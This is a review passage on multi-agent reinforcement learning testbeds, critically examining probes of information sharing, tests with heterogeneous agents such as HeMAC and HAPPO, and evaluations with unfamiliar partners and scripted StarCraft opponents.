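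One of five layouts passed the test in Overcooked V1, where both cooks see everything, and nine of 11 passed in Overcooked V2, whose designers hid information from teammates. Tessera and colleagues see this as validating the probe. It is reasonable evidence that the score tends to rise when agents see different things, but not that the agents need each other's information to do well. A more direct test is to give each agent its teammates' observations and check whether the return improves, as Yang and colleagues did on SMACv2.

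Some positive results are also tiny. All five kitchens in Overcooked V1 passed the test for action coupling, which Tessera and colleagues attribute to rigid conventions about position, but the normalised scores were only 0.01 to 0.02. The partner's action therefore explained at most about 2 per cent of the remaining uncertainty. Any value above the shuffled average counts as a pass, and chance alone could put an estimate slightly above that average even if the true value were zero. Tessera and colleagues advise caution with borderline cases, and it is better to read the sizes of the scores alongside the counts.

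They also checked whether a probe could predict how agents behave under changed conditions. They added random noise, up to half of each feature's normal spread, to the observations of feed-forward IPPO agents in two MPE tasks. Performance fell more in *Simple Spread*, where actions depended more on observations, than in *Simple Reference*. This is the expected direction, but two tasks are too few to show that the probe predicts robustness in general.

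### Did SMACv2 add private information?

Six of the nine old SMAX maps and two of the three random ones (67 per cent of each) passed the test for private information flow. Tessera and colleagues conclude that the SMACv2 redesign may not have increased the flow of information between agents as intended. If they are right, a good score on SMACv2 is no stronger evidence of cooperation under hidden information than a good score on SMAC.

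The comparison is a weak test of the redesign, even apart from the problems with the probe. It used three random maps, so one different result would have changed the figure to 33 or 100 per cent. According to Rutherford and colleagues, SMAX uses StarCraft II's true sight and attack ranges, as SMACv2 does, even on its copies of the old maps. The audit therefore compared random armies and starting positions with fixed ones, but did not test the change in ranges.

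SMAX's scenarios also leave out the Extended Partial Observability challenge, which Ellis and colleagues added to SMACv2 to create private information. The 67 per cent result fits their view that randomness alone doesn't make the hidden information matter to teammates, but it isn't evidence about that challenge.

### Two readings of SMAX

Tessera and colleagues' 2025 and 2026 papers seem to disagree about SMAX. In 2025 they called the SMACv2 maps a significant improvement because recurrent agents beat feed-forward ones by a large margin. In 2026 they found no sign that these random maps involved more private information than the old ones.

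Both findings can be true, because an agent may need to remember something without needing to know what a teammate knows. For example, it may have to remember where it last saw an enemy that no teammate has seen. The 2025 evidence was also narrower, since it came from IPPO on one SMAX scenario, with five random units on each side, and included no old map for comparison. The audit included nine old maps, and memory helped on all of them. The median gain was 0.46 on the random five-unit map and above 0.9 on four of the old ones. SMAX divides its reward the same way on every map, so the gains should be roughly comparable. They aren't evidence that the random maps demand more memory than the old ones, at least in SMAX.

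The papers also give very different figures for how much agents rely on their observations:

| | Five random units (SMAX) | Hanabi, two players |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: observation and action | 22% | 69% |
| 2025: memory and action | 33% | 32% |
| 2026: observation and action, recurrent IPPO | 33% | 10% |

The 2025 paper uses its mutual information figures to argue that SMAX demands less grounding in observations and history than Hanabi. But its figures for memory are practically equal in the two environments, and memory improved the return only in SMAX. The size of the mutual information therefore doesn't show how useful memory is.

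For observations, the order of the two tasks reversed between the papers. The 2025 figures are percentages of the highest possible entropy, reached when an agent chooses evenly among all its actions. The 2026 figures are percentages of the entropy that the agents' actions actually had, which can't exceed that maximum. This change of scale could explain a rise, as in SMAX, but not Hanabi's fall from 69 to 10 per cent. Some difference in the training or the estimation must be responsible, and until someone finds it, these percentages are not a reliable way to rank testbeds.

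Neither paper tested StarCraft itself. SMAX has fewer unit types, makes weapon cooldowns visible, shows agents the last action of every unit in sight, and picks unit types for its random maps with equal probability. A team trained on SMACv2 might therefore score differently on every probe.

The results also depend on the algorithms, because the probes were run only on teams trained with IPPO or MAPPO. Agents trained with a stronger method might use memory in Hanabi, or find a shortcut in *Simple Speaker Listener* that makes memory unnecessary. In both papers, each agent had its own network, although most published SMAC results come from agents that share one. Agents with separate networks may learn different behaviors, and Tessera and colleagues listed parameter sharing in 2025 as something still to test.

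## Tests with teams of unlike agents

In most of the experiments so far, one neural network could have controlled every member of the team. Many practical teams have less similar members, such as a drone and a delivery truck, which have different sensors and controls. An algorithm that trains eight StarCraft soldiers well may not run on such a pair without changes. Researchers call teams of unlike agents heterogeneous, whether their members differ a little or in almost everything.

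### Degrees of difference

On SMAC's 3m map, the agents are three Marines with the same health, weapon and speed. On 3s5z, Stalkers and Zealots differ in health, speed and range, but every agent receives a list of numbers in the same order and chooses from the same numbered actions. Medivacs also fit this format, since their healing actions take the place of attacks. SMACv2 randomizes unit types but keeps the format. *MARL-BattleGrounds*, which gives its five classes distinct abilities, notes that SMAX units differ only in statistics such as health, speed and range.

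In other tests, teammates have different observation or action formats. In *Simple Speaker Listener*, one agent can only talk and the other can only move. In FireCommander, one of the tests in *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination* (2026), action agents receive no observations and must put out fires that separate perception agents have found.

| Team | Observation and action format | Abilities | Examples |
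|---|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | Same | Same | 3m, *Simple Spread*, *Pistonball* |
| Same format, different statistics | Same | Different | 3s5z, MMM2, SMACv2 |
| Different format | Different | Different | *Simple Speaker Listener*, FireCommander |

Agents whose observations and actions have the same format can still be very different. *HA-DiPO* (2026) trains two robots to carry a load together. Both receive 168 numbers and output five-number commands, but one robot walks on four legs and the other has wheels on its legs, so they move differently in response to the same command.

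Papers don't follow these distinctions when they label teams. *HySTAR* (2026) describes SMAC's units as heterogeneous, while *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba et al., 2023) calls SMAC's teams mostly homogeneous. Both descriptions are defensible, since the first refers to the units' statistics and the second to their format and roles. But an algorithm said to "handle heterogeneous agents" may have been tested only on agents with the same format. For example, *SDE-HARL* (Gian, Abdi et al., 2026) presents a method for heterogeneous agents and reports results on StarCraft II and Google Research Football.

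### Shared networks and padding

A common format makes parameter sharing easy. In a battle with eight units, a shared network learns from the experience of all eight, whereas a separate network for each unit learns only from that unit's. On mixed SMAC maps, the observation also includes the unit's type, so the shared network can learn different behaviours for Stalkers and Zealots. These tests let algorithms benefit from sharing but rarely include situations where sharing is impossible or harmful.

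Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a game in which sharing does great harm. An even number of agents, $n$, each pick 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all pick 0 and the second half all pick 1, or the other way round, and otherwise it earns nothing. Agents that run the same policy and have nothing to tell them apart must all pick 0 with the same probability $\theta$, so the expected reward is

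$$J(\theta) = 2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}$$

The shared policy's expected reward is highest at $\theta = \tfrac12$, where it equals $2/2^n$. Separate policies can get a reward of 1 every time, so the shared policy gets at most half as much with two agents and about 0.2 per cent as much with ten.

Adding an agent number to the input solves this game, because the network can learn that agents 1 to 5 should pick 0. Most SMAC implementations add this number. Zhong and colleagues argue that the number isn't enough when agents have different abilities and goals, because what the network learns from one agent can interfere with what it has learned from another.

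Agents with different observation or action formats can't share a network until their inputs and outputs are the same size, which is usually achieved by padding. Suppose a drone observes 20 numbers and chooses from five actions, while a truck observes 60 numbers and chooses from eight. Padding adds 40 zeros to the drone's observations and three dummy actions to its list.

Padding makes the network larger, and the network has to learn that the same input means battery level for the drone and distance to a junction for the truck. The drone may also waste turns on dummy moves unless a mask rules them out. Some agents have continuous controls, which designers often replace with a fixed list of options. With ten evenly spaced options for a steering angle between −45 and 45 degrees, the two closest to the middle are −5 and 5, so the vehicle can't drive straight ahead.

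An algorithm's poor results with padded agents may therefore come from the padding. QMIX, for example, could use a separate network for each type of agent, because its mixing network takes one value from each agent and doesn't depend on the format of the observations behind that value. Many people describe QMIX as a method for agents of the same type, but that restriction comes from implementations that share one network among all agents, as the original PyMARL did.

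### The Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge

Few tests had agents with different observation or action formats when *The Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge* (Dansereau, Lopez Yepez and colleagues, 2025) introduced the HeMAC environment. *Simple Speaker Listener* is tiny, and PettingZoo's maintainers had removed *Prospector*, the one Butterfly game whose agents differed in observations, actions and dynamics. Dansereau and colleagues, who work at the defence and technology company Thales, built HeMAC on PettingZoo's AEC interface.

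In HeMAC, a team searches a two-dimensional map for moving targets. It can include three types of agent:

| Type | Movement | Part in the team |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Flies low in any direction | Reaches the targets, but sees only a short distance around itself |
| Observer | Flies high and fast, and steers like an aeroplane | Sees far ahead through a narrow camera and passes on the positions of targets, but can't reach them |
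| Provisioner | Drives along a road network | Recharges Quadcopters and collects targets |

The 11 scenarios belong to three challenges. In Simple Fleet, Quadcopters and Observers pursue one target at a time, and a new one appears whenever they reach it. Fleet has several targets, buildings that Quadcopters must fly around, and batteries that run down. Observers can fly over the buildings but must stay near one to transmit. Complex Fleet adds Provisioners, and Quadcopters can carry only one target at a time to a gathering point. Each scenario name gives the number of agents of each type, so 20q3o5p has 20 Quadcopters, three Observers and five Provisioners.

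The whole team earns 10 points for reaching a target and, in Complex Fleet, 25 for retrieving one. A Quadcopter that hits an obstacle loses 20 points, as does an Observer that goes too far from the map. Only the agent at fault loses these points, so by default HeMAC is not strictly a Dec-POMDP, although Dansereau and colleagues define it as one.

HeMAC offers discrete and continuous actions, and padded formats for algorithms that need them. Dansereau and colleagues hope researchers will develop methods that work without padding.

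### What the first results can support

Dansereau and colleagues trained IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX on one scenario from each challenge, with 10 runs of 1 million steps per algorithm, and compared the results with a hand-written heuristic. In the heuristic, Observers circle the map, Quadcopters fly to positions that Observers report, and Provisioners drive at random between junctions and recharge Quadcopters that need it.

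On Simple Fleet, with one Quadcopter and one Observer, IPPO and MAPPO clearly beat the heuristic. On Fleet, neither significantly beat it. On Complex Fleet, MAPPO did worse than both the heuristic and IPPO, and IPPO did not significantly beat the heuristic. Padded QMIX had the worst results overall and did poorly even on Simple Fleet.

Dansereau and colleagues conclude that current algorithms perform worse as the agents differ more from one another. This may be true, but their experiments don't rule out other explanations. The team also grew from two agents to four and then to about six, and the scenarios added obstacles, batteries, extra targets and carrying limits. Any of these changes could make the task harder, even for identical agents. The results also cover only three of the 11 scenarios, and the label on the Complex Fleet result, 3q1o2p, doesn't match any scenario on the published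 list.

One million steps is also very little training. Researchers commonly train for 10 million steps on SMAC, and Papadopoulos and colleagues used up to 100 million in Overcooked. A HeMAC run took one to two hours on a laptop, so runs ten times as long would be practical. The short training may have hurt MAPPO's results most. Its critic learns from the global state, which includes all the agents and targets and the road network, so it has more to learn from the same number of steps.

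The settings may also have held the algorithms back. All the networks were feed-forward, so a Quadcopter that lost sight of a target had no memory of the target's position. The discount factor was 0.9, which reduces a reward 20 steps away to 12 per cent of its value and one 50 steps away to about half a per cent. If a Quadcopter needs 50 steps to fetch a target and bring it back, the 25-point reward is worth about 0.13 points when it sets out. The agents therefore had little reason to learn to deliver targets, whether or not they differed from one another.

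QMIX may have failed for reasons other than padding, such as the different settings that on-policy and off-policy methods often need, or its inability to represent tasks where one agent's best action depends on another's action at the same moment. Dansereau and colleagues suggest that the cause is QMIX's shared action value or its assumption that agents are alike. A version with a separate, unpadded network for each agent type would test whether that assumption is the cause.

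They also compared IPPO with and without parameter sharing within each agent type, and sharing did not help. They attribute this to one network having to learn different strategies, but that doesn't fit the experiment, because a network shared only by Quadcopters never has to do an Observer's job. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) reports a consistent result from a rotating-partner study on HeMAC. With 3 million training steps, IPPO's average reward was 125 with separate networks and −4 with networks shared within types.

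The largest gap in the HeMAC results is that they include no methods designed for unlike agents. Dansereau and colleagues left these methods for future work, and nobody seems to have published results for them on HeMAC since.

### Algorithms designed for unlike agents

The best known of these are heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO) and HATRPO, which Kuba and colleagues introduced. Each agent has its own network, so formats can differ without padding. IPPO and MAPPO can also run with separate networks, but in HAPPO and HATRPO the agents update their policies one after another, each taking account of the changes the others have just made.

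Zhong and colleagues use a small game to show why it can matter whether agents update together or in turn. Suppose two robots stand at a narrow door, and each can wait or go. The team earns 2 if exactly one goes, 0 if both wait, and −1 if both go and collide. If each robot currently waits 80 per cent of the time, the team earns 0.6 on average. Each robot calculates that going would earn $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 1 = 1.4$ and waiting only 0.4. If both switch to going at once, they collide every time and earn −1. If robot A switches first, waiting becomes the better choice for robot B, and the team earns the maximum reward of 2.

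HAPPO does this without collecting new experience after each update. When it is agent $m$'s turn, the algorithm replaces the advantage $A$ in the PPO formula with

$$A \times \frac{\bar\pi_1(a_1)\cdots\bar\pi_{m-1}(a_{m-1})}{\pi_1(a_1)\cdots\pi_{m-1}(a_{m-1})}$$

where $\pi$ is an agent's old policy and $\bar\pi$ its new one. In the example, robot A used to go 20 per cent of the time and now always goes. Recorded moments in which A went count five times as much, and those in which A waited count for nothing, so robot B learns only from the moments that match A's new behaviour. In practice PPO keeps each change small, so the weights stay much closer to 1. The agents update in a new random order each time.

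Kuba and colleagues proved that an idealised version of this procedure never lowers the team's expected return. Zhong and colleagues extended this theory to prove that the methods converge to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve the return by changing its policy alone. The proofs assume that every agent sees the full state, which is not true in SMAC or HeMAC. A Nash equilibrium can also be a poor result, as when the agents always choose the safe action in the matrix game that trapped all nine algorithms tested by Papoudakis and colleagues.

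The methods for unlike agents have no clear lead on SMAC. The table shows averages of the median win rates that Zhong and colleagues report, from at least three runs per map.

| | HAPPO | HATRPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten SMAC maps | 84% | 89% | 88% | 84% |
| Five SMACv2 scenarios | 40% | 41% | 43% | 46% |

These ties are evidence that the methods can do without parameter sharing and not lose much performance, even where sharing should help. They are also weaker than the 2021 result, in which Kuba and colleagues reported that HAPPO and HATRPO significantly outperformed IPPO and MAPPO on every task.

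Results differ in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which, like MABrax, divides a simulated robot's body among several agents. On five tasks with modest numbers of agents, HAPPO generally did slightly better than MAPPO. When 17 agents had to make a humanoid robot walk, HAPPO succeeded and MAPPO learned nothing. But MAPPO's agents shared one network in this experiment, so HAPPO's advantage could come from separate networks, from updating agents in turn, or from both. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of sharing on a walking robot with two or six agents, and HAPPO did worse when its agents shared a network. On tasks with two robot hands, HAPPO still did better when MAPPO's agents did not share parameters, which suggests that updating in turn helps too.

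*HALO* (2026) later tested unlike agents in simulated tasks where a human and a robot work together physically. After 2 billion steps, HATRPO succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and HAPPO in 77 per cent. HATRPO took 1.3 billion steps to settle at its final level and HAPPO 1.8 billion. These tasks are very different from HeMAC's, but the long training times add to the doubt about results after 1 million steps. The table of success rates doesn't include IPPO or MAPPO, so it doesn't show whether the specialised methods are better than the general ones.

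### When unlike behaviour pays

Agents built alike may still need to behave differently, though some teams may do perfectly well when all their agents behave alike. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) shows how this depends on the reward.

In their model, each agent has one unit of effort to divide among several tasks. A function $T$ turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score, and a function $U$ combines the scores into the team's reward. With two agents and two tasks, where $r_{ij}$ is the effort of agent $i$ on task $j$,

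$$R = U\big(T(r_{11}, r_{21}),\ T(r_{12}, r_{22})\big)$$

Suppose $U$ adds the two scores. Two identical agents might each split their effort evenly between the tasks, while two specialists would each put all their effort into a different task.

| Score for each task | Even splitters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effort | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Average effort | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
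| Smallest effort | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Scoring a team by its largest individual effort suits tasks where one agent is enough, such as finding a lost object. Scoring by the smallest effort suits tasks like carrying a stretcher, where the team can lift only as much as its weaker member. In every row, a pair of identical agents can earn at most 1, however they divide their effort.

Amir and colleagues define the heterogeneity gain as the best reward of a team whose members may act differently, minus the best reward of a team whose members must act alike. Here the gain is 1 for the largest effort and 0 for the other two. It can't be negative, because a team that is free to act differently can also choose to act alike.

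In general, the gain from using unlike agents depends on how $T$ responds to inequality. A function is Schur-convex if it never falls when the same total effort is divided more unequally, and Schur-concave if it never rises. The maximum is Schur-convex, the minimum is Schur-concave, and the average is both. If $T$ is Schur-concave, the gain is zero, because any team can be replaced by identical agents who each use the team's average allocation. This keeps the total effort on each task the same but divides it evenly, so no task's score falls and the identical agents do at least as well as the original team.

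If $T$ is strictly Schur-convex and the team's reward rises whenever any task's score rises, the gain is positive unless identical agents do best by putting all their effort into a single task. The gain also depends on $U$, which combines the task scores into the team's reward. If the reward is the larger of two scores, specialists have no advantage, because identical agents could all put their effort into one task and earn as much. If the reward is the smaller score, and each task's score is the largest effort any agent puts into it, specialists earn 1 and agents that split their effort evenly earn 0.5.

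When agents can't divide their effort between tasks, identical agents can do worse than specialists. Suppose there are two tasks, each scored by the average effort put into it, and the team earns the smaller score. If each agent must choose one task, identical agents all choose the same one and earn 0, while specialists split evenly between the tasks earn 0.5. SMAC has similar choices, such as on the 25m map, where the Marines are all the same unit type but have to pick different targets to avoid overkill.

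Amir and colleagues tested the theory by training teams whose agents had separate networks and teams whose agents shared one. In a one-step game with four agents and four tasks, the differences in reward matched the predictions. In longer games, where agents had to move to goals or chase opponents, the theory correctly predicted which reward rules gave separate networks an advantage, though not always its size. Amir and colleagues also used a program to adjust the reward rule to maximize this advantage. The resulting rules had a Schur-convex $T$ and a Schur-concave $U$, as the theory predicts.

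In another of their experiments, agents with a shared network learned to act differently when they could sense each other better, and the advantage of separate networks disappeared. *Simple Spread* probably works this way. Its distance penalty counts only the nearest agent to each landmark, which makes it a "largest effort" case where the agents should spread out. One shared network can learn to do this because the agents all see each other by default. A test that seems to require specialists may therefore do little to separate algorithms with shared networks from those without.

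The theory assumes that every agent has the same effort to spend and could do any of the tasks. It therefore applies to HeMAC's Quadcopters, which should spread out over several targets, but not to the division of work between Quadcopters and Observers, because Observers can't reach targets. Amir and colleagues leave open how the environment's dynamics interact with the reward.

### Measuring how unlike agents are

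Labels such as "same format" are crude, and it would be useful to have a number for how much agents differ. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed one. They are a different group from the one that retuned QMIX. They distinguish five ways in which two agents can differ:

- observation: what they see in the same situation;
- response transition: how their own state changes in response to the rest of the world;
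- effect transition: how their actions change the rest of the world;
- objective: what earns them reward;
- policy: how they choose actions from their observations.

Under the strict definitions, any difference counts. A Stalker and a Zealot are then heterogeneous in the same sense as a Quadcopter and a Provisioner, so the definitions alone can't separate 3s5z from HeMAC. Hu and colleagues therefore also measure the size of the difference. If $F_i(\cdot \mid x)$ is the distribution of outcomes for agent $i$ in situation $x$, the distance between agents $i$ and $j$ is

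$$d_{ij}^F = \int D\big[F_i(\cdot \mid x),\, F_j(\cdot \mid x)\big]\; p(x)\,dx$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and $p(x)$ is how often situation $x$ occurs. Suppose an order to drive forward moves one robot 1 metre and another 2 metres, and the robots respond identically to every other order. If a quarter of situations involve that order, the distance is 0.25.

Hu and colleagues use recordings made during training to estimate how much agents differ. A neural network compresses each agent's outcomes into a standard form, and they compare the compressed versions, either for one kind of difference or for several combined. In a small navigation task with two groups of two agents, they changed one property at a time, such as the agents' top speed or the order of their observations. The method correctly identified each change, and the combined distance between agents was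 much smaller within groups than between them.

The results on SMAC were less consistent. The measured distances between agents often didn't match their unit types on 3s5z and MMM, but matched them closely on the harder 3s5z_vs_3s6z and MMM2. The units' abilities cannot explain this difference, because the learning team is the same on 3s5z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z (three Stalkers and five Zealots), and the same on MMM and MMM2.

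The formula may explain this result, because $p(x)$ comes from training and the distance therefore depends on which situations the team gets into. In the robot example, the distance would double if the order to drive forward came up in half of the situations. On an easy map, Stalkers and Zealots may win without ever relying on their differences. Hu and colleagues also see the result as a sign that heterogeneity depends on how agents interact with their environment. A list of a map's unit types therefore doesn't show how much specialisation the map requires. The distance alone doesn't show this either, because it also depends on the training run.

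The estimates could also be wrong when the environment's rules are unknown. The compressing network then receives the agent's number as an input, so two identical agents could get different results and a distance above zero. The method assumes that observations are lists of numbers and needs padding when their formats differ, which makes it least convenient for teams whose agents differ most. The published tests don't include HeMAC.

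Hu and colleagues also used the distances to decide which agents share a network, regrouping them during training. On every task, their algorithm matched or beat the other sharing schemes they tried, but it trained at about 71 per cent of the speed of full sharing.

### What unlike teams add to a ranking from SMAC

Zhong and colleagues' experiments are the clearest evidence that testing on a team of unlike agents can change how algorithms compare. HAPPO and MAPPO with a shared network score about equally well on SMAC, but only one of them works on the 17-agent humanoid. Somebody who wants to train drones and trucks together needs this kind of result, and also needs to know whether an algorithm can run without padding, which SMAC scores don't show.

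A heterogeneous test is more useful for explaining why an algorithm fails if its designers change only the agents and keep the rest of the task the same. HeMAC's three challenges don't do this. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with a test in which simulated robot hands play the piano. Its basic task divides four hands equally between two agents. One variant gives one agent a single hand and the other agent three, but keeps the same piece of music and shared reward. Another keeps the equal split but lets the agents' ranges on the keyboard overlap.

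The algorithms, which included IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, had more difficulty learning with the uneven split than with the equal one. This supports Dansereau and colleagues' view that differences between agents make learning harder in themselves. But overlapping ranges made learning harder still and produced the clearest differences between the algorithms. The test used only one piece of music, and the agents all used the same kind of hand, so the order of difficulty could be different for a team of drones and trucks.

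## Tests that change the teammates or the opponents

With a few exceptions, such as the Prediction Game, the scores so far come from agents that had the same teammates in training and testing. In the StarCraft battles, they usually also fought the same scripted opponent. A team can do well this way by learning a convention that only its members share, or by exploiting a weakness in that one script.

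Testing robots only with the partners they trained with can hide their reliance on a shared convention. In the task with two doors, two robots earn 10 if they push the same door and nothing otherwise. Suppose a researcher trains 100 pairs separately, and half settle on the left door and half on the right. Every pair scores 10 in its own test. If the researcher then puts together robots from different pairs, their doors match about half the time, and the average falls to about 5. With ten doors, each chosen equally often, it would fall to about 1. Researchers call this kind of test cross-play. Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work with a new partner without practice.

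A scripted opponent causes a similar problem because it repeats its mistakes in every battle. Training rewards agents for exploiting those mistakes just as it does for fighting well, and a high win rate can come from either.

### Overcooked with unfamiliar partners

By 2019, agents trained against copies of themselves had beaten expert humans at Go, Dota and StarCraft. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) argued that this success would not carry over to cooperation. In a competitive game, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent does better than expected if the opponent errs, getting a reward of 7 instead of 3 in the paper's example. In a cooperative game, an agent that plans for a perfect partner might choose a path worth 8, but if the partner errs, both get 1, the worst possible result.

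They tested the idea in Overcooked, where every soup takes three onions and earns 20 points. In each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between people and split the recordings in half. They trained one network on each half to imitate a human player. One network served as a training partner, and the other stood in for an unfamiliar human during tests.

Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together, but when paired with the stand-in, they struggled to score as high as an agent that simply imitated a human. Agents trained with the first imitation did much better. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people and paired each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the first imitation scored higher than those trained with copies of themselves in three of the five kitchens, and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The difference was smaller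 than in simulation, probably because people learn an agent's habits and work around them.

Some of those habits were easy to see. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-trained agents used only the top pot. When a person started filling the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. In *Coordination Ring*, the agents usually acted as if everyone would go around the ring in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

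Carroll and colleagues also considered that the agent might have learned to handle unusual situations without learning anything about people. An imitation of a human is clumsy, so an agent trained beside it encounters many situations that never arise in self-play. They thought this explanation unlikely, but suggested training one agent on many kitchens to see whether wider experience would recover most of the lost performance.

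In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) attribute most failures with new partners in Overcooked to agents having seen too few situations, and consider the game unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. In their replacement game, also called OvercookedV2, agents need more than experience of every situation to coordinate well. According to *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), the cooks see only their surroundings, some know the recipe when others don't, and the recipe changes at random. A cook can pass on the recipe through an arbitrary signal, which a stranger would not understand, or by pressing a button that displays it, which needs no prior agreement.

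*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners during training. The researchers trained a pool of agents by self-play on randomly generated kitchens, added half-trained versions to represent less skilled partners, and froze the pool. They then trained a new agent with partners from the pool, again in random kitchens, while also teaching it to predict what would happen next.

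They first used a small grid game like the two-door task, in which two agents must go to the same one of two goals and stay there. An agent trained by self-play on many goal positions handled new positions well but did worse with a new partner. When both the partner and the positions were new, it scored about half as much as the agent trained with the pool. Varied environments alone did not stop agents from forming conventions in this game, so Gessler and colleagues' explanation for Overcooked doesn't apply to every game.

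In Overcooked, the agent trained with the pool did best in cross-play on the five original kitchens, although it had never trained in them and most of its competitors had. The agents trained in a single kitchen failed on 100 other kitchens that were new to all the agents. Zhang and colleagues also had 73 people play with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. The new agent earned significantly more than the other five, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

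The content of a partner pool matters as well as its size. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes more steps than onion soup. Agents trained for reward all learn to make onion soup, so a pool of them contains none that make tomato soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, an agent trained with this pool spoils it. A cross-play test among agents that all maximise the same reward can miss differences between people for the same reason.

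*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained agents on deliberately different conventions. In a study with 25 people on *Coordination Ring*, the resulting agent was the only one to beat the score of 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner. The evidence was weak (p = 0.045), and Zhang and colleagues later found that their own agent did better with human partners.

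### Strangers in Hanabi and HeMAC

Hanabi players may tell a teammate only the colour or number of cards, so they have to agree on what a hint implies. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to say "red" or "yellow" to mean that the teammate's newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand. Yu and colleagues reported high Hanabi scores for agents that had trained together, so the scores do not show whether those agents could play with anyone else.

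Even the score with a human partner can be misleading. *MARL-BattleGrounds* cites a 2021 Hanabi experiment by Siu and colleagues in which people rated a learned teammate far below a rule-based one, though their scores with the two did not differ. If people can choose whether to use such a system, their ratings probably matter more than the score.

A test on HeMAC had a more reassuring result. LeRoy and Kolb used teams of two Quadcopters and two Observers, and trained three policies for each agent, each with a different algorithm. At the start of every episode they drew one of the three at random for each position, so no policy could rely on particular teammates. They then compared the resulting PPO policies with ordinary IPPO, replacing one agent per episode with a policy trained separately using a different algorithm, Double DQN.

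| Method | Average reward with training partners | Average reward with an unfamiliar teammate |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 125 (SD 142) | 129 (SD 154) |
| Rotating partners | 153 (SD 157) | 175 (SD 180) |

IPPO performed no worse when a teammate was replaced. LeRoy and Kolb conclude that it had learned the game rather than just its partners' habits, and suggest that teammates already provide some variety because their behaviour keeps changing as they learn. But they tested only one kind of unfamiliar teammate. HeMAC also fixes much of the division of labour in advance, because Observers can't reach targets, so two independently trained teams have fewer arbitrary choices to disagree about than two cooks in a ring-shaped kitchen.

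They call the 45-point gain from rotating partners, measured with the unfamiliar teammate, not statistically significant because the standard deviations are large and overlap, but that doesn't follow. A standard deviation describes how much single episodes vary, while the uncertainty of an average shrinks as the number of episodes grows. With these figures, about 106 independent episodes per method would make a 45-point difference significant at the usual 5 per cent level. That calculation ignores differences between training runs, which could easily be larger, so the experiment doesn't settle whether varied partners help on HeMAC. Training with varied partners also required three times as many steps in total, because each position had three policies to train.

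### Partners whose interests differ

The cooks in Overcooked and the players in Hanabi share one reward. Melting Pot, a suite that DeepMind released in 2021 and expanded in 2022, also includes games in which each agent has its own reward. Researchers train agents on a game and then place them among other agents that Melting Pot's designers trained separately and kept hidden. The score is the average return of the researchers' agents alone. In the *MARL-BattleGrounds* comparison of testbeds, Melting Pot 2.0 is the only suite known for partner tests that is not purely cooperative.

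When players' interests differ, an agent's score depends heavily on which unfamiliar players it meets. Suppose five players share a river, as in *Cleanup*. Cleaning takes 1 from the cleaner's reward and adds 0.5 to every player's, including the cleaner's.

| Test | Tested agents clean | Tested agents don't clean |
|---|---|---|
| One tested agent among four cleaners | 1.5 | 2 |
| Four tested agents and one stranger who never cleans | 1 each | 0 each |

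Agents that never clean score higher than agents that clean in the first test and lower in the second, so which policy looks better overall depends on how many tests of each kind the designers include. A high score in the first test is not evidence of cooperation, because that test rewards taking advantage of cooperative strangers. Scoring the total for all five players would reverse the result of the first test, because that total is 7.5 if the tested agent cleans and 6 if it doesn't.

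### Opponents that leave the script

Michalski and colleagues doubted that SMAC's opponent is StarCraft II's built-in AI, because its units behaved so simply. They ran three maps at different difficulty levels with the same random numbers, and agents acting at random collected the same rewards every time, to at least ten decimal places. They concluded that the built-in AI never gives the enemy units orders. Instead, they follow a single attack order in the map file, which sends them towards a point, usually where the learning team starts.

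Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SMAC-Hard*, found that trained teams exploit this. Enemy units that reach the point without finding a target get stuck there, so a team can hide at first and then attack them one at a time. Many teams win 3s5z_vs_3s6z this way. That map also accounts for most of QMIX's remaining lead over VDN in Hu and colleagues' comparison, so some of that lead may reflect how often each algorithm learned to hide.

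The Marines' turn-taking on 2m_vs_1z also works only because of the Zealot's original script. When Deng and colleagues gave the Zealot a script that keeps it chasing one Marine, that Marine had to keep running while the other fired. None of the five algorithms they tried won a battle, even after training against the new scripts.

These scripts belong to SMAC-HARD, a version of SMAC in which the opponent uses a randomly chosen script in each battle. Language models wrote the scripts. One model plans strategies for both armies, others turn the plans into code, and another suggests improvements based on simulated battles.

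Deng and colleagues ran two tests that are easy to confuse. One measures how hard the task becomes when opponents vary. On 10m_vs_11m, QMIX and MAPPO won nearly every battle against an enemy that always shot the nearest Marine, and against one that always shot the weakest. When they trained against an enemy that picked one of these rules at random for each battle, QMIX won 37 per cent of battles after 2 million steps and MAPPO won 39 per cent. A wounded Marine should step back if the enemy shoots whoever is nearest, but should draw its fire while the others attack if it shoots the weakest. Agents therefore have to work out which enemy they face before they know what to do.

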